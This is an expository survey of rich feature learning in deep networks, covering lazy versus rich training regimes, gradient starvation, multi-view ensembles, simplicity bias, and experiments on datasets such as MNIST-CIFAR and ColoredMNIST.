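# Rich feature learning in deep networks: can training find many useful features instead of a dominant few?

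## What a feature is, and two meanings of "rich"

Rich feature learning is when a deep neural network learns many distinct useful features, including some that its training task does not need. This matters because developers often train a network once, on one large dataset, and then reuse it on other data and for other tasks. Researchers disagree about why such a network can do badly on new data. Some think the network learns only a few dominant features, the simplest, most frequent or most predictive ones, and never learns the rest. Others think the network has often learned the useful features, but its last layer fails to use them.

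### Features and the last layer

A deep network passes its input through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. For each class, the last layer of a classifier multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The earlier layers do the harder work of turning raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into numbers that a weighted sum can use.

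Zhang and Bottou (2023) define these parts exactly in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*. A feature is a function φ that turns an input x into one number, and it need not match anything a person could name. A representation Φ is a set of features, and the one of most interest is the set that a network passes to its last layer. A linear classifier on Φ computes w·Φ(x), the weighted sum of the feature values.

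Networks get their features from training. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the weights of all layers in small steps that lower the average error on the training examples. The features arise as a side effect of lowering that error, without anyone specifying them.

Developers usually test a network on fresh examples from the same source as the training data, which is an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution test uses data or tasks that differ from those in training. The difference matters most when the training data contain a spurious feature, one that predicts the label there but not elsewhere. A core feature still predicts the label when the data change. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) uses a standard artificial case called ColoredMNIST, in which a network must tell whether a handwritten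 digit is below 5. The labels are deliberately noisy, so the digit's shape agrees with the label on only 75% of images. The digit's colour agrees with it on 80% of images in one training set and 90% in another, but on only 10% of the test images. A network that relies on colour is therefore more accurate on both training sets than one that relies on shape, but it mislabels 90% of the test images.

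### What a representation holds

To compare representations, Zhang and Bottou look at how well a linear classifier could do with each. For data from a distribution P, and a loss ℓ that scores the gap between a prediction and the true label y, they define

C\*(Φ) = the minimum, over all weights w, of the average of ℓ(w·Φ(x), y) on P.

C\*(Φ) is the lowest loss that any last layer can reach while the features Φ stay fixed. Adding features can never raise it, since the last layer can give them zero weight. If adding Φ₁ to Φ₂ lowers the loss, so that C\*(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) < C\*(Φ₂), then Φ₁ holds information that Φ₂ lacks. If neither representation lowers the loss when added to the other, the two carry equivalent information.

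"Information" here means what a linear classifier can use. Information theory has a different measure, mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is a poor measure of representations because processing an input cannot add to what the input already reveals about the label, so a representation that merely copied the pixels would get the top score. For example, let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1 at random, and let the label be their product. The raw inputs determine the label, so their mutual information with it is as high as it can be. But a linear classifier on x₁ and x₂ does no better than always predicting zero, which gives a mean squared error of 1. With the single feature x₁x₂, the error falls to 0. Both representations have the same mutual information with the label, but their C\* differs because a linear classifier can use only the second.

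The loss also depends on P, and much of the later argument relies on this. Suppose labels are +1 or −1 equally often and the loss is squared error. In the training data, two features, a and b, both equal the label on every example. In the new data, b still equals the label, but a is +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of the label.

| Representation | Lowest cost, training data | Lowest cost, new data |
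|---|---|---|
| a alone | 0 | 1 |
| b alone | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 |

Adding b to a doesn't help on the training data, but on the new data it lowers the loss from 1 to 0 and raises accuracy from 50% to 100%.

In the same example, a network can fail on the new data because it lacks feature b or because its last layer gives b too little weight. A network that has only a cannot get below a loss of 1 on the new data, even if its last layer is refitted. A network that has both features fits the training data perfectly with any pair of weights that sum to 1, and training may settle on any such pair. With all the weight on a, the loss on the new data is 2, which is worse than answering zero every time. With an even split, it is 0.5. Refitting the last layer on the new data brings the loss to 0 in either case, because the network already has b. Deep Feature Reweighting, a popular remedy that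 refits the last layer this way, assumes that the network has learned both kinds of feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls this a highly nontrivial condition that theory has yet to justify.

The two networks have the same in-distribution accuracy. Zhang and Bottou prove more generally that if training could minimise the expected cost on P exactly, with no limit on the features available, any two solutions would carry equivalent information on P, and combining them would not help there. The theorem does not cover other distributions, where representations that are interchangeable in training, like a alone and b alone, may have little in common.

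In practice, researchers estimate C\* with a linear probe. They freeze the representation, train a linear classifier on it for some label of interest, and measure how well it does. A probe can score well even on an untrained network, because with enough random features almost any smooth function of the input becomes linearly readable, as Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) stress in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They scrambled two coordinates with a fixed random transformation and fed the result to small networks, some trained to recover the coordinates and some with random weights. Once the networks had about 100 hidden units, a probe recovered the coordinates equally well from the trained and untrained ones. They also measured how much of the features' variance the coordinates explained. At 1,024 units, it was 99% in networks trained with weight decay (a penalty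 on large weights) and about 20% in the untrained networks.

A high probe score means that a linear classifier can read a quantity from a representation. To show that training put it there, we need to compare the score with that of an untrained network. A quantity can also be easy to read even if it accounts for very little of the representation's variance, which makes features harder to count.

### "Rich" as a regime of training

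Theorists of deep learning use "rich" differently, as the opposite of "lazy". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast with a network of 200 hidden units that learns to imitate a network of three. Only a constant that multiplies the output changes between runs. When the constant is 30, the network is in the lazy regime. The error falls even though the hidden weights barely move, because tiny changes to many weights add up to a large change in the output. The network behaves like a linear model on the features it started with. When the constant is 0.1, the network is in the rich regime, and the hidden weights grow and turn until they cluster around the directions of the three units they are imitating.

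Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, shows why theorists treat the contrast between lazy and rich training as a scale. In a very wide network, requiring that training be stable and that every layer contribute to it determines nearly all the settings for learning rates and initial weights. The one remaining choice is the size of the updates to the hidden representation, which Karkada calls richness. Richness in this sense measures how far features move, not how many there are.

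Rich training often reduces the number of distinct features. In the imitation example, 200 units that began with scattered directions ended up near just three directions. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) characterises the rich regime as a whole by its task-specific, low-dimensional representations. Lazy training is less selective. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), which solves the training of linear networks exactly, finds that it treats all features equally. In the small networks of *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), the rich ones ignored inputs that were irrelevant to the task, while the lazy ones projected every input at random into the hidden layer.

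Whether this narrowing helps depends on the inputs or tasks the network is given next. In the last of those experiments, only the rich networks gave correct answers on a region of inputs missing from training, but that region required the same features as the other inputs. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) describes how, when the task changes, the compression that makes rich training efficient can eventually trap a network in a state from which it learns new things poorly. Even on a single task, rich training doesn't always help. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) reports that fully connected networks, which have no built-in assumptions about image structure, make more errors on image data in the rich regime than in the lazy one.

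### Measuring dynamical richness

*Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) bases a measure of richness on this narrowing. The measure compares the features that enter the last layer with that layer's outputs. The outputs of a network that distinguishes C classes occupy C dimensions. If the features span only those dimensions, the score is 0, the richest possible. Surplus features move it towards 1. By this measure, training is richest when it leaves the fewest features.

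For a single fixed task, a network that uses few features can perform much better than one that uses many. Nam and colleagues trained the image classifier VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. With batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity during training, the network ended with 100 significant features and a test accuracy of 72.0%. Without it, the network was lazy, spread its output over many more of its 4,096 features, and reached 21.7%.

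They also tested networks on a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which the first ten pixels of each image encoded the correct label during training and a random label at test time. A network with all layers trained was rich. It relied on ten features that tracked the code, and it generalised poorly. A lazy network, with only its last layer trained, used the whole image and generalised better. The code corresponds to feature a, and the digit's shape to feature b.

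The rich network may have had other features that the count missed. Counts of this kind pick out directions with large variance, but Kutluozen and colleagues found with probes that a linear classifier can sometimes read quantities that account for very little of the variance.

The measures also do little to show whether the features are any good. Nam and colleagues trained the network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which is similar to CIFAR-100 but has ten classes, once with true labels and once with fully shuffled ones. The scores were nearly the same, 0.031 and 0.034, while test accuracy was 95.0% and 9.5%. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, ran the same check on three families of measures. Most failed to separate true labels from shuffled ones. One that tracks changes in how the network relates examples to each other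 did separate them on an artificial task, but rescaling the network's output removed the difference while hardly changing the test error. They conclude that such measures capture the strength of feature learning but not its quality. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, find the lazy-rich split too coarse and propose a finer measure, based on how few dimensions are enough to keep the classes apart. This measure still describes only the classes one chooses to examine, not what else the representation could support.

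Two experiments suggest that the two meanings of "rich" can diverge. Weight decay, an ordinary training setting, may make training richer in the theorists' sense while leaving a representation that is less useful for other tasks. When Nam and colleagues raised weight decay from 0 to 0.001 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their score fell from 0.05 to 0.003, where lower means richer, and test accuracy rose from 93.5% to 94.8%. Zhang and Bottou trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, with a weight decay of 0 or 0.0005, and then probed its features on CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. When they trained on CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered the probe's accuracy by only about three points. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the set-ups differ and neither team measured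 both kinds of richness.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were trying to learn many features before the terms "lazy" and "rich" learning came into use. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning through Divergent Discriminative Feature Accumulation*, Szerlip, Morse and colleagues (2014) proposed collecting features without a task or an error to minimise. An evolutionary search generates small feature detectors and records each one's output on all 60,000 MNIST training images. It keeps a detector only if its outputs differ enough from those of the detectors already collected. After the collection is complete, a classifier learns to recognise digits from these features.

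With 1,500 features the classifier's test error was 1.42%, and with 3,000 it was 1.25%. A control that generated detectors in the same way but chose which ones to keep at random got 1.63% and 1.61%, so selecting for novelty lowered the error at both sizes. Detectors with entirely random weights did worse, at 2.21% and 2.00%. The broad collection was meant to serve whatever task came later, but the experiment tested it on only one task and one dataset.

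In *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision*, Song, Stewart and colleagues (2017) asked why training on labels should yield few features. They define the signal for a new feature as the information it gives about the label beyond what the features already learned provide. These signals cannot add up to more than the entropy of the label, which is the total uncertainty about it. With ten equally common classes, that total is about 3.3 bits, so among any 100 features, at least one must have a signal of about 0.033 bits or less, however large the dataset. In the two-feature example, the signal for b is exactly zero once the network has learned a. Song and colleagues called this feature competition. The bound follows from simple arithmetic, but they also assumed that a feature with little signal is hard to learn, and supported this assumption with an experiment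 on pairs of digits.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the word "rich" to this line of work in a 2022 paper, which named their method Rich Feature Construction, or Bonsai. The method trains a network repeatedly, each time blocking the features found before, and merges the results into one representation with "a palette of potentially useful features". They developed it because they had tried nine published methods for making a network favour core features on ColoredMNIST, and all nine failed when training started from random weights.

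## Theory: why gradient descent favours dominant features

Song and colleagues assumed that a feature is hard to learn when it adds little to what a network already has. To test this, theorists write equations for how the weights change during training and try to solve them. They can do this only for simplified networks and data, where they choose the useful features beforehand. Training usually uses gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would lower the error.

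### Deep linear networks

The simplest network with more than one layer is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. With two layers, it computes W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it does change how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out these learning dynamics in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

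The analysis assumes squared error, and inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The data then affect training only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and target outputs. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate directions. Each direction pairs a feature, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, with a pattern in the outputs. The direction's singular value s measures how strongly the two vary together, and is called the feature's strength.

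If the weights start small and already line up with these directions, each direction develops independently of the others. Let w₁ be the first layer's weight on a direction and w₂ the second layer's. The network's response to the feature is the product w₁w₂, and the error is lowest when this equals s. Gradient descent on ½(s − w₁w₂)² changes the weights at the rates

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂) and τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂),

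where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Each weight's growth depends on the size of the other. From a small start the two are roughly equal, so the product u = w₁w₂ obeys

τ du/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

While u is tiny it grows exponentially, at a rate of 2s/τ. Growth levels off as u approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve, with a long wait, a quick rise and a plateau. Solving for the time it takes to get from a starting value u₀ to a later value u₁ gives

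t = (τ/2s) · ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))].

Apart from the logarithmic factor, the time to learn a direction is proportional to 1/s. The table gives the learning times, in units of τ, for one direction with s = 4 and another with s = 1, both starting from u₀ = 0.001. For comparison, it also includes a single-layer network, in which the response approaches s at the rate (s − u)/τ.

| Time to reach | s = 4 | s = 1 |
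|---|---|---|
| Half of s, two layers | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 99% of s, two layers | 1.61 | 5.75 |
| Half of s, one layer | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 99% of s, one layer | 4.6 | 4.6 |

When the two-layer network has learned 99% of the strong direction, it has learned only 2.4% of the weak one. The one-layer network learns both at the same pace, so depth causes the sequential learning. In the two-layer network, the weights for a direction must build up in both layers before the network can learn that direction quickly.

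The solution is exact only for the special aligned start. Saxe and colleagues also simulated a linear network and a nonlinear one, starting from small random weights, on 32 input patterns with 1,000 target outputs each. They found that both came reasonably close to the predicted curves, but they warn that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli applied the solution to hierarchical data in a second paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). Their smallest example has four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the network must learn the properties of each, such as whether it can move, fly or swim. The split between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the split between birds and fish, so it has a larger singular value and the network learns it first. Until the network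 also learns the split between birds and fish, it predicts for a while that salmon can fly. The paper also shows that networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones in larger hierarchies, and the same order had appeared in earlier simulations of a nonlinear network.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, restate the result in terms of saddle points, which are points where the error is flat but not at a minimum. The network has to leave one saddle point for each direction it learns, and leaving each one takes time proportional to 1/s. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* (2026) notes that other researchers have proposed this movement from saddle to saddle as a cause of simplicity bias in many kinds of network.

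In this model, a strong feature doesn't slow the learning of a weak one. The direction with s = 1 would take just as long to learn if it were the only one in the data. A weak feature is lost only if training stops too early or the hidden layer is too narrow. With fewer hidden units than directions, the network ends up learning only the strongest ones.

The model also explains little about redundant features, because it assumes that inputs are uncorrelated. Features a and b from the earlier example both equal the label on every training example. They therefore act as a single direction in a linear network, which would give them equal weight if its initial weights were very small. So the 1/s law explains why weak features are learned late, but not why a network would leave out a feature that predicts the label as well as the one it uses.

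### Gradient starvation

For that we need a model in which features compete. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)). Here m is the margin, the network's output multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. It is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The gradient that an example contributes, for any weight in the network, contains the factor

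1/(1 + e^m),

which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In other words, each example's contribution is scaled by its remaining error. Before training, when m = 0, the factor is 0.5. Once a dominant feature has brought the margin to 5, the factor is about 0.007, roughly 75 times smaller. The factor applies to every weight, including those that could have picked up a different feature from the same example.

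Suppose a linear classifier has two input features, a, which is +3 or −3, and b, which is +1 or −1. The sign of each matches the label on every training example. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent increases the weight on a three times as fast as the weight on b. The weight on a also multiplies a value three times as large, so a contributes nine times as much to the output. When the margin reaches 5, a supplies 4.5 and b supplies 0.5. If b were the only feature, it would supply all 5. On new data where a is right only half the time, the classifier does no better than guessing, because its output follows a whenever the two features disagree.

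Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes that activate separate hidden units from the start. Every example of the first class contains one feature, and a fraction λ of them also contain a second. Neither feature ever appears in the other class, so both are perfectly reliable. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. They prove that the network's confidence in an input with only the second feature is then at most

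1 / (1 + e^(−λ·log((1 − δ)/δ))).

If the second feature appears in a tenth of the examples and δ is 0.0001, this limit is 72%. If it appears in a hundredth, the limit is 52%, barely above chance. This is partly because the rarer feature gets fewer updates. Starvation adds to the effect, because every example that contains the rarer feature also contains the common one, which has already used up most of the signal.

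They also trained a standard network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening the dogs and darkening the cats. It classified every altered test image correctly but got only 43.2% right on the original photographs. They conclude that brightness starved all the other features. The result shows that the network's answers depended on brightness, but they did not probe the network, so it may have had features for ears or whiskers that its last layer ignored.

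Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined the effect in *Gradient Starvation*. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy with weight decay when there are two classes and two features of unequal strength that are slightly coupled, meaning that both appear in the same examples. In a numerical case with two examples, they raised the first feature's strength from 2 to 6 while keeping the second's at 2, and the response to the first feature rose while the response to the second fell.

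Their best-known illustration uses the two-moons dataset, in which each class is a crescent-shaped cloud of points in a plane. When the crescents interlock so that no straight line can separate them, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that follows their shape and uses both axes. When a slight shift opens a narrow gap between the classes, the network can reach almost zero loss by using the horizontal axis alone, and the curved boundary disappears. The new boundary runs very close to some of the points, so small changes to those points would put them on the wrong side. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large outputs, which they call spectral decoupling, restored it.

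The theorem proves only that the output makes too little use of a feature, not that the network fails to learn it. It assumes the lazy regime, in which features barely change during training. The two-moons network was not lazy, but the picture of its boundary also shows only the output. Its 500 hidden units started from random weights, so the hidden layer may well have kept responding to the vertical axis.

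### Does starvation exclude a feature or only slow it?

Pezeshki and colleagues describe starvation both as preventing the remaining features from being learned and as slowing their learning. For cross-entropy, "slowing" is more accurate, since 1/(1 + e^m) never reaches zero. The limit that Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved also rises during training. With λ = 0.1, it is 61% when δ is 0.01 and 72% when δ is 0.0001.

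The slowdown is so severe, though, that it can amount to exclusion. For the limit to reach 90%, δ would have to be about 3 in 10 billion. Similarly, in the example with a and b, doubling the margin from 5 to 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5 did, and b would still supply only a tenth of the margin.

Training longer would not fix that imbalance, because the proportions never change. On data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves a linear classifier towards the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. This solution therefore determines which features the classifier relies on in the long run. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the max-margin solution can rely mainly on a spurious feature even when a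 core feature predicts every label perfectly.

In their model, each input has 300 coordinates. One is the core feature, which always equals the label. Another is a spurious feature, ten times as large, which agrees with the label on 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The other 298 are random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples for 50,000 passes through the data reached a training loss of about a billionth and 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%.

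The classifier used the spurious feature for the examples where it worked and memorised the rest from their noise. This needs smaller weights than using the core feature does. Because the spurious feature is so large, a small weight on it gives most examples a good margin. If there are many noise coordinates, their weights can then be tuned to raise the margins of the few remaining examples a lot while hardly changing the others. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the spurious feature than on the core one whenever the spurious feature is large enough, it fails on few enough examples (under a tenth of the data) and there are enough noise coordinates. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than there are training examples, so having too many weights is not the cause.

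They use this to criticise both earlier explanations. A preference for simple features early in training doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. The starvation theorem relies on a condition that their linear task violates, yet spectral decoupling still helps on that task. I find the first criticism stronger. It shows that the order of learning cannot be the full explanation, though it doesn't refute starvation as an account of learning speed.

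The choice of loss changes the outcome. Puli and colleagues' theorem covers every loss whose tail falls off exponentially, as that of cross-entropy does, but leaves open those that fall off more slowly. They also prove that, with more examples than coordinates, any linear classifier that gives all training examples the same margin must use the core feature alone. Squared error with targets of +1 and −1 reaches zero only at such a solution, so in this task it would avoid the spurious feature. Pezeshki and colleagues also suspect that squared error suffers less from starvation. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that the hinge loss keeps the gradient strong until an example's margin reaches 1, then cuts it off completely. The network can learn nothing more from that example, so under this loss starvation does prevent it from learning the starved features.

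In Puli and colleagues' model, the core feature is already an input to the classifier, but the classifier gives it too little weight. Refitting the weights on data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label would largely fix this. Their result therefore supports the view that the last layer is often the source of the problem.

### Multi-view data

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, describe a case in which the network never learns the missing features. They ask why averaging the outputs of several networks improves accuracy even when the networks differ only in their random starting weights. They argue that this happens because most inputs can be recognised in several ways. A car has wheels, headlights and windows, and any one of these is usually enough to identify it.

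Their introductory example has two classes, with features v₁ and v₂ for the first and v₃ and v₄ for the second. In 80% of examples, both features of the correct class appear at full strength. In another 10% only the first of the two appears, and in the remaining 10% only the second. Every example also contains one feature from the wrong class at a tenth of full strength.

In the first stage of training, the random starting weights favour one feature in each class, say v₁ and v₃, and the network learns these quickly. They are enough to classify 90% of the examples, which then contribute almost no gradient. In the second stage, the remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn v₂ and v₄, so it memorises these examples from their noise instead. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy is 90%, because memorised noise doesn't help classify new examples. The second stage is gradient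 starvation again, except that here chance determines which feature becomes dominant. Neither feature has to be simpler or more frequent, and even if one is consistently somewhat stronger, the starting weights can make the other dominant.

The theorem covers a large number of classes, k, with two features each, all at right angles to each other. An input consists of k² patches. A few contain features, and the rest hold only noise and faint traces of features. A fraction µ of the examples show only one of their class's features at full strength. The network has two layers, applies the same weights to every patch and is trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, with high probability, all the predictors below classify the training data perfectly but differ on new data.

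| Predictor | Test error | Features learned |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.49µ to 0.51µ | about half |
| One network, trained further to match a second | at most 0.26µ | about three quarters |
| Ensemble of several networks | at most 0.001µ | practically all |
| One network trained to match the ensemble | at most 0.001µ | practically all |

The first two error rates follow from the share of features the networks lack. One network lacks about half the features, so it fails on about half of the examples that contain only one feature. Two independent networks both lack a given feature about a quarter of the time.

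The last row shows that a single network can represent all the features. Distillation, which trains a student network to match another network's outputs, works here because of the faint traces. Suppose the student has learned v₃ but not v₄, and is trained on an example of the first class that contains a trace of v₄. The ensemble gives the second class a small score because of the trace, while the student gives it none. The student already classifies the example correctly, so it would learn nothing from the label, but the difference in scores still produces a gradient towards v₄.

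Experiments with real images fit this account. On CIFAR-100, one type of network averaged 76.4% accuracy, an ensemble of ten reached 81.1%, and a single student network trained to imitate the ensemble reached 79.0%. Training the sum of ten networks as one large model gave 73.2%, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from size. Combining ten students added 1.4 points to the average student's accuracy, while combining ten ordinary networks added 4.8 points. This smaller gain would be expected if each student already had most of the features.

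Networks in the lazy regime, where features stay fixed during training, behaved differently. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, the best single network reached 31.9% accuracy, an ensemble 38.3% and the jointly trained sum 41.5%. Distillation gave 31.4%, no better than a single network. An ensemble helps in this regime because it supplies more features, but a student cannot learn the features it lacks.

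Ensembles also did not help on artificial data drawn from bell-shaped distributions, which suggests that their benefit depends on the structure of the data as well as the randomness of training. To test for redundancy more directly, Allen-Zhu and Li trained new networks on the intermediate layer of an existing one, keeping only an eighth of its channels. Single networks lost 5.3 points of accuracy but ensembles lost only 1.6, which shows that many parts of the layer carry overlapping information. These experiments support the theory only indirectly, because none of them identifies the features that a given network lacks.

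If the account is right, refitting a single network's last layer cannot make up for the half of the features that the network lacks. The account also explains how combining networks can help in-distribution. Zhang and Bottou's theorem on equivalent information rules this out for perfect training, but here each network fits its finite training set perfectly without reaching the lowest possible error on new examples.

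### When a complex feature is worth its cost

In the models so far, the fate of a feature depends mostly on how training unfolds. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask instead how much training data it takes to justify using a complex feature. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible, you can first send a model that predicts them and then send corrections for what it gets wrong. A more complex model takes more bits to describe but needs fewer corrections. For N examples, the best model is the one that minimises

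L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost.

Suppose a simple model takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a complex one takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The complex model takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per label, so it gives a shorter total code only beyond 2,500 examples. In general, the switch to the complex model comes later if the complex feature is harder to describe, and sooner if it predicts much better than the simple one.

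Whether more data helps out-of-distribution then depends on which feature is more complex. If the spurious feature is simple and the core feature is complex but more predictive, the network needs a minimum amount of data before it switches to the core feature. More data can also hurt when the training data come from several sources, such as different hospitals, each with its own spurious patterns. A model that identifies the source of each example and uses that source's patterns is complex, but it can be more accurate on the training data than one that uses only the core feature. With enough data, training favours this model despite its complexity, and the network then fails on data from a new source. In that case, the core feature dominates only when the amount of data is between a minimum and a maximum.

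The theory also gives no reason to learn feature b alongside feature a. Feature a alone already predicts every training label, so its D is zero. Adding b would make the model longer without reducing D, however many examples of the same kind one collects. Only data in which a sometimes fails would justify the added length.

Marty and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by training networks on data in which only that feature predicts the label, and adding up the extra loss before the networks have learned it. A simple feature is therefore one that a network learns from few examples. With this measure, the theory predicted quite accurately when networks would switch features in a partly artificial image task. But the measure takes as given that some features are quicker to learn than others, which is much of what theories of gradient descent are meant to explain. The measure also suggests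 that pretraining can help, since a network that has already learned part of a complex feature can learn the rest from fewer examples.

### The case for the bias

A preference for dominant features often helps. When test data resemble the training data, features that stand out in training usually work on the test data too, while the fainter ones include many coincidences. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation protects a network from overfitting in this case. Tachet des Combes and colleagues similarly argue that concentrating on frequent features leads a network to ignore the quirks of individual examples.

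*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which a linear classifier could account for most of what a network learned early in training, and the network learned more complex functions later. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), a large body of work links simplicity bias to good generalisation, and one group improved performance on image tasks by building in a preference for simple functions. Dragutinović and colleagues compare learning directions one at a time to following a curriculum. In their experiments, an optimiser that learns all directions at the same speed was more likely to memorise separate cases than to find the rule they shared.

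The bias can be too strong even in-distribution. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work that found transformers, the type of network behind most language models, prefer simple functions so strongly that researchers could construct noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can learn to play chess or learn to follow the arrows, and either gives perfect results on the book. They see no harm in the network learning about the arrows, but once it has learned to follow them, training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

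### What the models leave out

In all these models the theorist supplies the features, either as directions in the input or as a list of candidates. A real network has to build a feature such as "has wheels" from pixels over many layers, and may learn only part of it or learn it mixed with something else. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their theory compares models with entirely separate features and predicts sudden switches between those models, whereas the networks they trained shifted gradually.

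The models also disagree on what makes a feature dominant. In deep linear networks it is the strength of a correlation, in the work on starvation it is size or frequency, in the multi-view model it is luck, and in the compression account it is a short description. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* points out that research on simplicity uses several non-equivalent definitions. In an artificial dataset, one can make a feature dominant in all these senses at once. In a photograph, the most frequent feature may be neither the simplest nor the most predictive, and the models would then make different predictions.

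They also simplify training. Most of the proofs assume tiny steps, plain gradient descent and carefully chosen starting weights, while developers use large steps, random batches of examples and more complex optimisers. These choices can matter a great deal. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which gender is a spurious feature for predicting hair colour, Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training (accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst) by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both make training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing, but support this with loss curves from only two settings.

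## Experiments with features planted in the data

Nobody can list all the features in a photograph or say which is the simplest or most predictive. Researchers avoid this problem by building inputs out of parts that each carry one known feature. They decide how complex each feature is and how often it agrees with the label. After training a network on these inputs, they scramble one feature at a time, replacing that part of each test example with the same part of another example picked at random. The scrambled part looks as it did in training but no longer carries any information about the label. If accuracy falls to chance, the network relies on that feature alone. If accuracy stays the same, the network's answers do not depend on it.

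When a network ignores a feature, scrambling that feature cannot show whether the network doesn't represent it or represents it but gives it no weight in the last layer. Researchers tell these cases apart by comparing linear probes on the trained network with probes on an untrained one. A network can also use a feature that accounts for so little of the representation's variance that anyone looking only at the largest patterns of activity would miss it.

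| Outcome | Effect of scrambling the feature | Linear probe for the feature | Effect of refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | None | No better than on an untrained network | Adds only what random features offer |
| Present but unused | None | Better than on an untrained network | Brings the feature into use |
| Present and used, but small | Accuracy falls | Accurate | Not needed |

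### Digits stacked on photographs

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset called MNIST-CIFAR, which others have since used to test new training methods. Each image has a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Either half is nearly enough to identify the class. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, reaches 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

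Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 stacked images, and all four classified the test images almost perfectly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, scrambling the photographs left every network's score at 1.00, while scrambling the digits lowered the scores to between 0.50 and 0.54. Two other choices of digits and objects gave the same result. The networks also stayed just as confident when the photograph contradicted the digit, so a check for low confidence would not have detected the conflict.

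Shah and colleagues also made synthetic data so that they could control feature complexity exactly. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight cuts that separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear coordinate needs one cut, because one class lies above 0.1 and the other below −0.1. In a k-slab coordinate, the two classes alternate in k bands, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts. One dataset had a linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, each of which predicted every label. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the linear coordinate alone. A wide network did so even when the data had 249 complex coordinates and only one simple one. When the linear coordinate was removed, the same networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy, so neither limited capacity nor a lack of data had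 kept them from using the slabs before.

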